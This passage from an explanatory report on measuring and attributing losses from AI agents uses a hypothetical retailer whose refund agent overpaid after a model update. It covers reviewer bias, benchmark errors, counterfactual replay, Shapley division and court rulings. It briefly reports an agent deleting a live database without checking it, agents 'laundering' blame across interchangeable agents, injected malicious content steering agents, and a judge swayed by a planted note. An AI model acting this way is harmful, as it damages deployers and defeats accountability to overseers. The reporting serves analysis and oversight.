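The evidence is stronger for a related problem, *outcome bias*, which affects judgements of the decision itself even when everyone knows the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the quality of decisions in 15 medical cases from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performed a heart operation that relieves pain and adds years of life but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.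 Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70. The students often remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably shrank the effect.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count, although that estimate is much less precise.

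Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. An investigator with a sparse audit trail, as in the OpenClaw case, may have little other evidence. A full trace removes most of the reason to rely on the outcome, because the reviewer can read the information the agent had.

### How far to trust a single verdict

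Like the retailer's reviewers, the makers of agent benchmarks must decide which action the rules require in each case. They have made many mistakes, even though they usually have more time and clearer rules than a claims handler.

The best-studied example is τ-bench, the original version of the test that Cao examined. On a public leaderboard of agents, Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists known problems with 24 of the 50, including wrong answer keys and keys that contradict the rules. Princeton HAL now bases its main results on the other 26. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 shop tasks gave the simulated customer too little detail. One customer was supposed to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the key accepted only one. After the researchers corrected the answers and filled in the missing details, GPT-5's score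 on the airline tasks rose from 45.3% to 78.9%. Some of that gain came from clearer requests, so it doesn't mean that the key had mislabelled a third of the model's work. But a deployer who took 45.3% as a measure of the agent's competence would have badly underestimated it.

Some answer-key errors are mundane. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that correctly told a customer that two remaining flights cost $402 and $306, or $708 together, but failed because the key required the number 1628 in its reply. The paper gives this as an example of a wrong target. Newer tests need correction too. When people checked the 580 tasks written for *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), they found that 101 needed fixing before release.

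*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine benchmarks in which systems apply written rules to cases. In one, the system must decide whether a summary of an agent's actions shows that the agent broke a rule, which is very close to the retailer's question. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records, 780 records in all, with identical text but conflicting labels. They don't claim to know which labels are right. The summaries may have left out the facts that distinguished the cases.

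Correcting answers one by one doesn't repair an ambiguous rule. Sierra, which owns τ-bench, fixed many of the benchmark's tasks after outside audits, according to its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement. The revisions left the rule on upgrading a cheap ticket in order to change it as it was, and Cao found that the new answer keys for two tasks about such upgrades give opposite answers.

Language models could judge all 1,000 refunds, but they also reach different verdicts when a rule is vague. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models judge whether replies complied with each of 56 rules. For two of the vaguest rules, at least one model dissented in more than 85% of scenarios. One of those two rules asks the model to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit". Guidance on how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement. Using only one model as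 the reviewer may hide a rule's ambiguity, since *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that models tend to settle on one reading of a contested term and omit the others.

An AI reviewer's verdict can also change with the other material in its prompt. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that judges gave significantly different verdicts on 64.9% to 78.9% of rules, depending on the model, when they saw the rule within a full set instead of alone. They were generally more lenient with the full set. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge confirmed for itself that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly and gave the run 0.99. When someone added a false note from an "expert", the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the note and failed the run with 0.70.

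### Running the review

Fischhoff's readers couldn't ignore an outcome when asked to, and AI judges seem to have similar trouble ignoring earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested an explicit warning on one combination of model and task, and the warning didn't reduce the effect. It is therefore safer to withhold such information from reviewers than to ask them to disregard it.

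For the retailer, this means cutting off each trace just before the payment and asking reviewers what a competent clerk could defensibly do next. Reviewers then see the information the agent had, but not the payment, the $80,000 total, the model update, any later fraud or complaint, or an apology the agent wrote afterwards. Including some refunds from ordinary weeks would stop them from assuming that every case is suspect. The same method works for a dramatic loss such as the PocketOS deletion. Engineers could review the trace up to the delete command without being told that the volume held a live database, because the agent hadn't checked whether it did.

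Several reviewers should judge each case without seeing one another's verdicts, and each should explain their verdict in a sentence. Two reviewers may disagree about a fact that another document could settle, or about a word that no document defines, and their explanations can help identify which.

The retailer can then measure how well they agree. Raw agreement flatters reviewers, since two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa*, for two reviewers, and *Fleiss' kappa*, for three or more, correct for this:

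kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When errors are rare, kappa can be low even if reviewers agree on most cases. If two reviewers each flag 3 refunds out of 100, but only one refund is on both lists, they agree on 96 of the 100 cases. Yet kappa is only about 0.31, because two people who rarely flag anything will agree on most cases by chance. It is best to report both kappa and the percentage of cases on which reviewers agree. Both measure consistency rather than correctness, so managers who share a prejudice against refunds will score very well even if their judgments are wrong.

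Where reviewers still disagree, the retailer should report the disputed cases as a range rather than take a majority vote and discard the minority view. The range preserves the disagreement for whoever has to negotiate over those cases. Some texts have more than one reasonable reading. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites research in which people's disagreements about a text's meaning persisted as researchers collected more judgements, and even after readers received more context.

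### Judging the 1,000 refunds

The retailer draws 200 of the 1,000 refunds at random and gives them to three reviewers. All three call 80 of them proper, mostly because the order history supports treating the customer as valued or because the delay made the goods useless, as with a costume that arrived after the party. All three call another 90 wrong, and they split two to one on the remaining 30.

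Each refund has three pairs of reviewers to compare. All three pairs agree on the 170 unanimous cases and one pair agrees on each split case, so pairs agree 90% of the time. If the splits went each way equally often, pairs would agree about 50% of the time by chance, and Fleiss' kappa would be (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. That is high by the usual conventions, but the reviewers still disagreed on 15% of the refunds.

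| Verdict | In the sample | Scaled to 1,000 refunds | At $80 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | 80 | 400 | $32,000 |
| Wrong | 90 | 450 | $36,000 |
| Disputed | 30 | 150 | $12,000 |

The wrongly paid sum is therefore $36,000 if every disputed refund was proper and $48,000 if every one was wrong. The midpoint, $42,000 or 525 refunds, is a convenient working figure that treats half of the disputed refunds as wrong, but the retailer should quote the range beside it. Even $48,000 is far below the $80,000 that left the account.

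Sampling only 200 refunds adds a second uncertainty. The 95% margin of error on the 45% judged wrong is 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200), or about 7 percentage points either way. (It is nearer 6 after adjusting for the sample being a fifth of all the refunds.) With the 7-point margin, the $36,000 could range from about $30,400 to $41,600, and the $48,000 has a similar margin.

Reading all 1,000 traces would remove the sampling error, but the reviewers would probably still disagree about 150 or so of them, worth $12,000. Only a clearer standard would reduce that disagreement. Suppose 20 of the 30 disputes in the sample were about who counts as a valued customer. If the retailer had defined the term in its instructions, for example as anyone with ten orders in the past two years, the disputed share would have fallen from 15% to 5%, and the range would have been $4,000 wide instead of $12,000. The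 retailer can add the definition now, but it should apply it only to future refunds, because the agent didn't have that rule when it issued the March refunds.

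## Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

The retailer's working figure of $42,000 for 525 wrong refunds compares what happened with faultless handling. A loss is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so its size depends on which alternative the retailer chooses. The retailer also has to estimate that alternative, because nobody can observe it.

### Three comparisons for the same week

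Suppose human staff, working from the same instructions on the same complaints, would have made 50 such errors, and the previous version of the model would have made 100.

| What the retailer compares the agent with | Extra wrong refunds | Loss | What the figure suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct handling of every case | 525 − 0 = 525 | $42,000 | The accounts |
| Human staff | 525 − 50 = 475 | $38,000 | The decision whether to keep the agent |
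| The previous model version | 525 − 100 = 425 | $34,000 | A complaint about the update |

The accounts should show $42,000, because the retailer paid out that amount in error. Staff doing the same work might have lost some of it too, but that doesn't reduce the retailer's actual loss.

A manager who is considering returning the work to staff needs the $38,000 figure. Staff would have wrongly paid out $4,000 themselves, so the switch would not have saved the full $42,000.

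If the retailer complains about the update, the supplier can fairly answer that the old model would have lost $8,000 on the same complaints. The update made the retailer $34,000 worse off, and if the retailer claimed more, it would be asking the supplier to pay for errors it had already tolerated. But comparing each version only with the previous one is a poor way to monitor an agent. If every update adds 50 errors a week, each comparison shows only $4,000 in added weekly losses, but after ten updates the agent is losing $40,000 a week more than it did at the start.

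The retailer has to apply one standard of error to all of these histories. If it counted all of the disputed refunds as wrong instead of half, the agent's total would rise from 525 to 600. The totals for staff and for the old model would probably rise too, so the retailer couldn't keep subtracting 50 or 100. Ideally, the same reviewers would judge samples from each history without knowing which history a sample came from.

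The alternative also has to be specific. "Without the update" could mean that the old model stayed in place, or that the provider spent another month testing and released a better one. "Without the agent" could mean human staff, or an ordinary program that never refunds late deliveries.

### Estimating a history that nobody saw

The retailer can use the same replays that show what influenced a single refund to count the wrong refunds a change produced across a whole week's cases. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses a refund agent as its main example and describes five changes an investigator can make at a chosen step: redraw the agent's decision, force a different action, alter a tool's result, edit the history, or swap the model from there onward. To measure the update's effect, the retailer would swap the model at the start of each case and leave the instructions unchanged.

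The retailer should replay every late-delivery complaint from that week, including those the agent refused. Suppose the agent would wrongly pay each of the 525 complaints it wrongly refunded in seven runs out of ten. If the retailer reran only those complaints, the unchanged agent would make about 368 wrong refunds. An investigator who had also reworded the instructions might credit the new wording with preventing the other 157, even though the drop was due to chance.

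A replay also can't easily show how other people would have reacted. A customer whom the agent refuses might write again or dispute the charge with the card company, and the recorded case contains neither response. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave out real ones with side effects. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step and reruns the rest. It executes the later steps where it can, for example in a Python interpreter. Where it can't, it predicts their results, which is closer to an expert's estimate than to a test.

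Replaying complaints one by one can also miss part of the effect because the update can change which complaints arrive. If word of easy refunds spread on Monday, some of Friday's complaints would never have arrived under the old model. Replaying Friday's complaints measures only the *direct effect*, which is how the update changed their handling. To measure the *total effect*, which also includes the extra complaints, the retailer would have to start the replay before word spread. The difference between the two effects can be large. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE*, a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a correct copy of the code, and 36.5% when they started from the code as earlier work had left it.

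Some harm doesn't appear in the trace of any one case. If an update makes the agent curt and customers gradually shop elsewhere, the retailer needs a comparison group to measure the loss, such as regions that didn't get the update. If the share of customers who buy again falls from 40% to 35% in the updated regions and from 40% to 38% elsewhere, the update probably accounts for 3 of the 5 percentage points. With 10,000 customers in the updated regions and a margin of $20 per purchase, the loss is 300 purchases, or $6,000. This estimate is valid only if the regions would otherwise have followed the same trend, which the retailer can partly check against earlier months.

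If every region got the update at once, the retailer can compare the bad week with an earlier one, but it has to allow for other differences between them. The bad week had unusually many late parcels. Suppose an ordinary week has a fifth as many, so the old model would have made 20 wrong refunds in it instead of 100. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute 505 wrong refunds, or $40,400, to the update, but $6,400 of that would be due to the extra late parcels. The retailer can avoid this mistake by comparing errors per late-delivery complaint.

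A large share isn't evidence of an effect either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs that tests whether malicious content can lead agents into unsafe actions. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the content had arrived in a response from an outside service, but 84.6% of the tasks the researchers could classify delivered it that way. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they couldn't tell from the data whether service responses were more or less dangerous than local files. Similarly, finding that 85% of the retailer's wrong refunds went to customers with a "valued" tag would be little evidence that the tag had an effect if 85% of all its customers had one.

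For a one-off loss that has no comparison group and can't be rerun, the only option left may be to ask people who know the business. They should say what they think would have happened otherwise and give low, likely and high figures. Much current work on agent losses rests on estimates of this kind. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) converts agents' traces into dollar losses by fixed rules. No insurer's records of settled agent claims were available, so the amounts are based on scenarios and 31 public cases. Experts audited 300 of the results and accepted 295 unchanged, which the paper treats as support for the labelling rules but not for the size of the losses.

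The formula also reduces each loss by an attribution factor based on the kinds of action in the trace. This is convenient for pricing thousands of cases, but a score for an action type such as "delete" or "write" can't show whether a particular loss would have happened anyway.

### Putting a price on the difference

Cash is the easiest difference to value. A wrong $80 refund costs the retailer $80 if correct handling would have cost nothing. If the right response to each of the 525 customers had been a voucher that cost the retailer $10, the loss would be $70 each, or $36,750. Goods are harder to value. If an agent wrongly sends out a replacement lamp that sells for $80 but cost the retailer $45, the loss is $45, unless the retailer then runs out of lamps and turns a buyer away.

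Lost data has no retail price, so its value is usually the cost of recreating it or the cost of doing without it, whichever is lower, plus the disruption in the meantime. Reasonable recovery work counts as part of the loss even if later events make it look unnecessary. PocketOS's founder spent a Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings that Railway later recovered. Nobody would have worked those hours without the deletion, and at the time it was reasonable to assume that the data was gone.

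For lost sales, insurers have a standard method, which the UK Supreme Court described in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), a case about businesses that closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. It starts from turnover in an earlier period, usually the previous calendar year, and adjusts that for trends in the business:

lost gross profit = (adjusted earlier turnover − actual turnover) × rate of gross profit

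Suppose a car rental firm's booking data is missing one weekend, and it takes $6,000. It took $10,000 on the same weekend last year and has grown by 10% since, so it would have expected $11,000. At a gross profit rate of 60%, the $5,000 shortfall costs it $3,000, because renting out fewer cars also reduces some of its expenses. The extra cost of keeping the business running, such as $500 for temporary staff, is typically covered as well. If some customers postponed their rentals to the next weekend, the firm should deduct the profit on those rentals from its loss.

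Staff time depends heavily on the comparison. A salaried engineer who spends 20 hours on an investigation would have drawn the same salary without it, so the extra cash cost may be zero. The retailer still loses whatever the engineer would otherwise have done. Overtime and outside contractors are simpler, since the firm would not have paid them at all. (Banks have their own rules on which of these costs enter a loss record.)

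Harm to reputation becomes a financial loss when people change what they do, for example by buying less or demanding better terms. The retailer can estimate that loss with a comparison group, as with the curt agent, but not from a count of angry posts. It also has to avoid counting the same dollars twice, because the figure for lost sales may already include purchases lost when a customer leaves after an outage.

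### Gains that came with the loss

The wrong refunds may have helped the retailer's reputation. Suppose the retailer compares customers who received one with similar customers who didn't, and finds that each wrong refund brings in $6 of extra profit on later purchases. The agent made 475 more wrong refunds than staff would have, so it earned $2,850 more in goodwill, and the manager's figure falls from $38,000 to $35,150. The accountant still records $42,000, because a later purchase doesn't repay the refund. If some customers had sent the money back, that would have counted as a recovery and reduced the net loss.

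A gain belongs in the calculation only if it would not have happened otherwise. For instance, the wages the agent saves the retailer count if the retailer would otherwise have used human staff, but not if it would have used the previous model, which would have saved them too.

Errors in opposite directions should be counted separately. If an agent wrongly paid 525 refunds and wrongly refused another 525 of the same size, the retailer's bank balance would be the same as if the agent had handled them all correctly. But the agent would have made 1,050 errors, and the retailer might still owe refunds to the customers who were refused.

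### Two causes and one loss

The $34,000 is the effect of the update on a retailer with vague instructions. The provider could reply that the update would have done little harm to a retailer with clear ones. To test this, the retailer writes clear instructions and replays the week's complaints under each set of instructions, with and without the update.

| Wrong refunds | Clear instructions | Vague instructions |
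|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25 | 100 |
| New model | 50 | 525 |

The usual legal starting point is the *but-for test*, which asks whether the result would have happened without the supposed cause. Without the update, there would have been 100 wrong refunds instead of 525, so the update accounts for 425. With clear instructions, there would have been 50, so the vague instructions account for 475. These add up to 900, but there are only 500 to explain, because 25 of the errors would have happened even with the old model and clear instructions. If the retailer charged the provider for 425 refunds and its own operations department for 475, it would charge a total of $72,000 for $40,000 of losses.

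The excess comes from wrong refunds that needed both causes. The update alone adds 25 wrong refunds, and vagueness alone adds 75. The other 400 occur only when both causes are present. Removing either cause would have prevented all 400, so the test counts them twice. This assumes that any refund that goes wrong with one cause present also goes wrong with both. Shah describes the same problem within a single run. When a failure needs two bad steps, each step appears fully responsible as long as the other stays bad, and their measured effects add up to about twice the total. If the other step is free to change, each can appear to have almost no effect.

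In other cases the but-for test misses a cause. Suppose a firm has two agents, and either would approve a refund if the other didn't. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so by this test neither caused the payment. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, warn that agents could exploit this by spreading a harmful act among interchangeable agents, which they call attribution laundering. They propose rerunning the incident with one agent removed and the others held to what they actually did, so that none can step in for it. C3, a method described in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), also isolates one agent's effect. It fixes the conversation up to that agent's decision, tries different messages or actions from the agent, and measures what follows.

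Sardianos and colleagues also offer an index that shows which way the but-for test errs:

index = (harm avoided by removing everything together − sum of harms avoided by removing each thing alone) ÷ harm avoided by removing everything together

The index is 1, the highest possible value, for the two interchangeable agents. If the retailer treats the update and the vague instructions as the two members of the group, the index is (500 − 900) ÷ 500, or −0.8. A negative value means that the separate effects overlap and fixing one cause would have prevented much of the harm. The index detects the problem but doesn't show how to divide the loss between the causes.

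### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is one way to divide the loss among its causes. It was originally a rule for sharing what a group earns together. To apply it to a loss, analysts add the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much harm each one adds. A cause's share is the average harm it adds over all the orders.

| Order | The update adds | Vagueness adds |
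|---|---|---|
| Update first | 50 − 25 = 25 | 525 − 50 = 475 |
| Vagueness first | 525 − 100 = 425 | 100 − 25 = 75 |
| Average | 225 | 275 |
| At $80 each | $18,000 | $22,000 |

The shares add up to the 500 refunds, or $40,000. The remaining 25 refunds, worth $2,000, belong to neither cause and bring the total back to $42,000.

For *n* causes, the share of cause *i* is

share of *i* = sum, over every group *S* of the other causes, of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

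Here *v*(*S*) is the number of wrong refunds when only the causes in *S* are present, and |*S*| is the number of causes in *S*. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the causes in *S* come before *i*. With two causes, each fraction is one half.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies this formula to systems of several agents whose actions have uncertain results. It shows that the formula keeps several properties people would want from a fair division. The shares add up to the total, causes that contribute equally get equal shares, and a cause that never changes anything gets nothing. Dividing two losses separately and adding the results gives the same answer as dividing them together.

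In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, the first car would still have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. Both would have failed 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6), so 0.12 of the crash was unavoidable, like the retailer's 25 refunds. The formula gives 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second. The first car gets the larger share because braking was more likely to stop it.

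That result depends on the baseline. Mu and Najib compare each car with one that does its best to avoid a crash, whereas the retailer compares the new model with the old one. If the retailer used the best model on the market as its baseline, both shares could change.

The calculation takes more computation with each added cause, because every combination of causes needs its own replays. Two causes make 4 combinations, five make 32 and ten make 1,024. Shah's method therefore samples some of the orders at random. Shah tried it on an artificial three-step process that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, where the shares should have added up to 0.91. The method gave those two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step almost nothing, for a total of 0.909. The test shows that the arithmetic works when someone already knows the structure of the process, which is much easier than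 dividing a loss caused by a real agent.

### Is an average a finding of fault?

The provider might object that the replays don't support the $18,000 figure. In the replays, 400 refunds occurred only when both causes were present. The Shapley value splits those refunds evenly between the two causes, but other ways of dividing them are equally consistent with the replays.

| Rule for the 400 shared refunds | Update pays | Vagueness pays |
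|---|---|---|
| All to vagueness | $2,000 | $38,000 |
| In proportion to what each does alone (1 to 3) | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Evenly (Shapley) | $18,000 | $22,000 |
| All to the update, because it came last | $34,000 | $6,000 |

The shares also depend on how someone lists the causes. Suppose the retailer's instructions neither defined "valued customer" nor covered late delivery, and the vagueness did harm only when both gaps were present. If the provider lists the gaps as separate causes, the cost of the 400 refunds is split three ways, and the update's share falls from $18,000 to about $12,700, even though the same events occurred.

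The list could be longer. A $50 ceiling on refunds would have stopped all 1,000 payments, but it would be odd to call its absence the origin of the problem. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests diagnoses of agent failures by replay, acknowledges a similar gap in its scoring. It gives credit for a change that would have made the run succeed, even if that change doesn't address the earliest cause.

These objections are right that the average is a convention. Mu and Najib say that their account of responsibility is not definitive and that they aren't trying to formalise moral responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements, so the retailer shouldn't expect a court to arrive at $18,000 on its own.

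But somebody has to divide the 400, and more replays won't help, because removing either cause prevents all of them. An even split at least treats both sides alike and never charges more than the total. The split can then be adjusted for fault. If the provider had promised to give notice of changes and didn't, its share should probably rise, and if it had warned customers to define their terms, its share should fall. The Shapley division is a reasonable default when neither side has shown that the other was at fault, provided they agree on the list of causes before they see the results. Without that agreement, it is more honest to report that the update's share lies between $2,000 and $34,000.

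### How a court handled concurrent causes

In *Arch*, the UK Supreme Court faced the same weakness in the but-for test and declined to divide the loss. The Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, brought the test case on behalf of policyholders after the government restricted businesses in March 2020 (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2021). Many of the policies covered business interruption that followed a case of a notifiable disease within a set distance of the premises, typically 25 miles.

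The insurers relied on the but-for test. They argued that even if there had been no COVID-19 within 25 miles of a particular pub, the government would still have closed the country's pubs because of cases elsewhere. The court agreed that it probably would have, but rejected the conclusion that the local cases therefore didn't cause the closure. It discussed an example in which 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody destroyed the bus. The court held that each case of the disease was a separate and equally effective cause of the restrictions, so a policyholder needed only one case inside the radius.

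One insurer, QBE, proposed weighing the cases inside the radius against those outside. The court saw no principled way to choose a threshold, such as 30% or 40% of cases inside the radius, and found nothing in the policies that set one. It also regarded the loss as indivisible, because no part of a closed pub's lost income could be attributed to any particular infection. It said weighing might be appropriate where the loss can feasibly be apportioned. Part of the retailer's loss can be apportioned, because 25 refunds were due to the update alone and 75 to vagueness alone. The 400 refunds that needed both causes are as indivisible as the pub's income.

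The court also had to decide what the businesses would have earned otherwise. The insurers wanted to remove only the insured event and leave the rest of the pandemic in place, so a restaurant forced to close could not claim for diners who would have stayed at home anyway. The court held that the comparison should leave out everything with the same underlying cause, so it assumed there was no pandemic. Unrelated events still count. If the restaurant's star chef had been due to leave on 1 April, the insurer could deduct the trade the restaurant would have lost as a result.

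This approach can also count against the policyholder. The court cited an American case in which a casino damaged by Hurricane Katrina wanted to compare its income with what it would have earned if the hurricane had hit all its competitors but spared it. The American court rejected that comparison. The same question would arise if a faulty model update disabled the agents of many online shops at once. A shop that calculated its loss as if only its own agent had kept working would be claiming for sales to its rivals' customers.

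*Arch* overruled an earlier English decision, *Orient-Express*, which had let an insurer leave out income that a New Orleans hotel would have lost anyway because of the hurricane damage to the city. The barristers' chambers 3VB (2023) considers the findings in *Arch* relevant to all types of insurance claim with concurrent causes. A later ruling, reported by the law publisher ICLR, applied the same test to policies covering disease at the premises themselves. According to Level 27 Chambers, Benjamin Teng and Hannah Williams argue in an article that *Arch* and a 2024 Court of Appeal decision take the law of obligations beyond a strict but-for test.

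The judgment is about what insurers had agreed to cover, and the court said that fault is irrelevant to that question. The judgment therefore doesn't settle a dispute between the retailer and its supplier. For an insurance claim, though, it suggests a very different result from the Shapley division. The court restated an established rule for when two about equally effective causes combine to produce a loss. If the policy covers one cause and doesn't mention the other, the insurer pays in full. If the policy expressly excludes the other, the exclusion generally prevails.

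Suppose the retailer's policy covers losses from faulty model updates and doesn't mention unclear instructions. If a court treated the two causes as about equally effective, the insurer would owe for the 400 shared refunds as well as the 25 due to the update alone, or $34,000 before the deductible. If the policy excluded losses from unclear instructions, the insurer would probably owe only for the 25, or $2,000. If the retailer and insurer both preferred to split the shared losses, for a total of about $18,000, they would have to write that split into the contract.

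## Who has to pay under law and contract

The replays put the update's share of the loss at $18,000, but the retailer can collect that money only if it has a legal ground, such as a broken promise, for a claim against a specific party. A customer misled by an agent may also have a claim against the deployer, whether or not the deployer can recover the money from its suppliers.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

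The best-known ruling on a deployer's responsibility to customers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case over a few hundred Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline said it didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week, and Air Canada refused.

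Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The words "separate legal entity" are his, but later accounts, including a news report quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), attribute them to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

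Moffatt won on *negligent misrepresentation*, which is a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it didn't treat the chatbot's answer as a binding offer. It awarded Moffatt the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares, which it calculated as $650.88, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Its figures for fares, taxes and charges give $670.88, but it made two $10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favour.

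The ruling has little weight as precedent. The tribunal handles small claims informally, and its decisions don't bind courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on documents alone. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used, and it relied on contract terms without producing them, so the case doesn't show whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems about right.

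### Later rulings on statements, purchases and payments

A Munich court issued a higher-profile ruling on AI statements in June 2026. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court treated AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, as Google's own words. The summaries had tied two publishers to scams, a connection that appeared in none of the cited sources, according to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this, as Rivers had rejected a similar argument from Air Canada.

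Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to end a US suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI-generated statements. The decision lets the case continue but doesn't establish that Google is liable.

The main ruling so far on shopping agents concerns hacking law. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can buy things on Amazon at a user's direction, and Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026), so the user accessed Amazon's computers. The software's design mattered to the ruling. Comet runs on the user's own machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions back, as Rijo (2026) explains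 in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The court lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity and returned the case to the lower court. It left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision doesn't settle who pays when such an assistant buys the wrong thing. The law firm ZwillGen reads it as suggesting that a developer isn't automatically responsible for what its agent does. If other courts extended that reasoning to losses, it would hurt deployers, because a retailer using a vendor's agent is in much the same position as the shopper. But many business agents run on the vendor's servers, which weakens the comparison.

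Banks are also setting their own rules for payments. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reported in October that JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents that try to log in with customers' credentials. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank also warned that customers who give an agent their credentials would bear the losses. But customers may still have rights under payment law that the bank can't remove by announcement.

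Whether the law treats an AI agent as a tool or as an employee, the deployer is usually responsible for what it tells customers. But a firm can sometimes escape liability for an employee who acted far outside the job, and that is harder to argue about a tool. In an essay that Heaton summarises, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, as it would a human writer the firm had hired.

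### Contract, negligence and product liability

There are three main routes from a loss to a payment. The table applies them to the retailer's claim over the update.

| Route | What the claimant has to show | The retailer's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise, a breach of it and a resulting loss | The vendor's terms limit what it pays |
| Negligence | A duty to take care, carelessness and resulting harm | The retailer lost only money |
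| Product liability | A defect that caused a kind of harm the law covers | A wrong refund injures nobody and damages no property |

Contract also governs most of what the retailer owes its customers. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a firm is bound by a representative it has presented as authorised, even if it privately told that person not to act. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the doctrine applies only by analogy, but the same reasoning holds because a customer in the retailer's official chat window can't see the agent's instructions. In nearly all US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software to form a contract that no human has reviewed. However, a customer who realises that an offer must be a mistake, such as a new car for $1, usually can't enforce it.

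If the retailer stops its agent after the agent has promised refunds but before it has paid them, the retailer may still owe some of them. A promise of a gift may not be binding, but a promise that settles a complaint probably is. The retailer could therefore owe an $80 refund that all three of its reviewers called wrong. The reviewers judged what a competent clerk would have done, while a court would look at what the customer could reasonably believe.

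The retailer might instead ask the customers to return the money. Many legal systems let someone who paid by mistake recover the payment, but these customers can argue that the retailer offered the refunds freely and that they have since spent the money. Few retailers would risk their customers' goodwill to recover $80 from each.

### Why lost money is hard to recover

A *pure economic loss* is a loss of money that doesn't follow from injury or damage to the claimant's property. In *Spartan Steel*, an English case from 1972, contractors carelessly cut the power to a factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that metal. It couldn't recover the profit on the batches it would have melted while the power was off, although the same carelessness caused both losses.

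Courts draw this line for two main reasons. First, one careless act can cost a huge number of people money, as when a severed cable stops every business in a district, and the total could be far out of proportion to the fault. Second, businesses can protect themselves in advance through contracts or insurance. The rule has exceptions, including one for careless statements that someone reasonably relies on, which is how Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss. English and German law are restrictive, while French law has no general bar on recovering such losses.

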